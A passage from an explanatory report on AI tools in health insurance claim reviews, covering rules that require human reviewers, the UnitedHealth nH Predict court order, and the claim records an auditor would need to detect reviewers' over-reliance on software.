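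The result also depends on how an analyst classifies reviews. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that the AIDE Institute, a research group, counted 27.5% of AI-related Glassdoor reviews as negative at companies where leaders' talk about AI had outpaced its use. The share was 7.2% at companies stronger on implementation than on talk. Both figures are far below Glassdoor's own 53%, so the two analyses must have used different reviews or different definitions of negative. The reviews are useful for finding problems to investigate, such as bad summaries, but they cannot show how often the software is wrong or whether adjusters decide worse with it.

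### What the rules require of a reviewer

US rules mostly govern who may refuse care and what the decision must be based on. In Medicare Advantage, federal regulations require a doctor or another professional with suitable expertise to review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. If the patient appeals, the person who reconsiders the case must not have taken part in the first decision. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers they could use software to predict the length of a stay, but could not stop paying for care based on that prediction alone.

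Federal rules for most employer and individual plans also bar insurers from basing a reviewer's hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely that person is to support refusals. A bonus for refusing claims would clearly break this rule. A target for agreeing with software is harder to classify because it penalizes approving either more or less than the software recommends, although in practice it could discourage a coordinator from approving more days.

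Some states have gone further. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement.

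None of these rules sets a minimum time for reading a file, limits the number of cases per day, or requires insurers to report how often their reviewers override software. A regulator may therefore find it easy to confirm that a qualified doctor signed a refusal, but hard to tell whether she had a real chance to disagree. KFF notes that Congress is considering AI legislation, so the federal requirements may change.

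### Records an auditor would need

The order in the UnitedHealth case is a useful starting point for an audit. The judge told the company to hand over its policies and training materials for nursing facility claims since 2017, and documents on what it built nH Predict to do, including whether it meant the tool to replace doctors' decisions. She also ordered it to disclose the savings it expected on post-hospital care, and to hand over the records of its internal AI Review Board and documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make care recommendations. She did not require the source code or the data behind the tool.

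Those documents can show what a company intended and rewarded. An auditor also needs records of individual claims, including those the insurer approved, to find out what reviewers did.

| Record for each claim | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The software's output and version, and when the reviewer opened it | Whether she saw the advice before the evidence |
| Which documents she opened, and for how long | Whether she looked at the evidence that could have changed the decision |
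| The coordinator's reason for referral and the doctor's decision | How often doctors disagree with the referral |
| Whether she accepted or overrode the advice, and why | Whether she can tell wrong advice from right |
| Her caseload that day and any targets that applied to her | Whether decisions change under pressure |
| The result of any appeal, and any new evidence | Whether the first reviewer could have known better |

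The fourth record has to include accepted advice, because the inspectors of veterans' claims could not detect over-reliance from overrides alone. The third record is easy to misread. If doctors refuse 98% of the cases they receive, coordinators may be referring only hopeless cases, or doctors may be signing whatever they are sent. An expert panel can find out which is happening by judging a random sample of the files.

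Comparing error rates across caseloads can help show whether more time would improve decisions. Suppose the panel finds that 8% of refusals are wrong on days when a doctor has 20 cases, and 15% on days when she has 40. If the insurer assigns cases to doctors at random and the cases are no harder on busy days, the extra errors probably come from the workload. Hiring more doctors would then be a better remedy than another warning about automation bias. If the error rate is 15% on both busy and quiet days, the auditor should look next at the targets and at what happened to the last few people who disagreed with the software.
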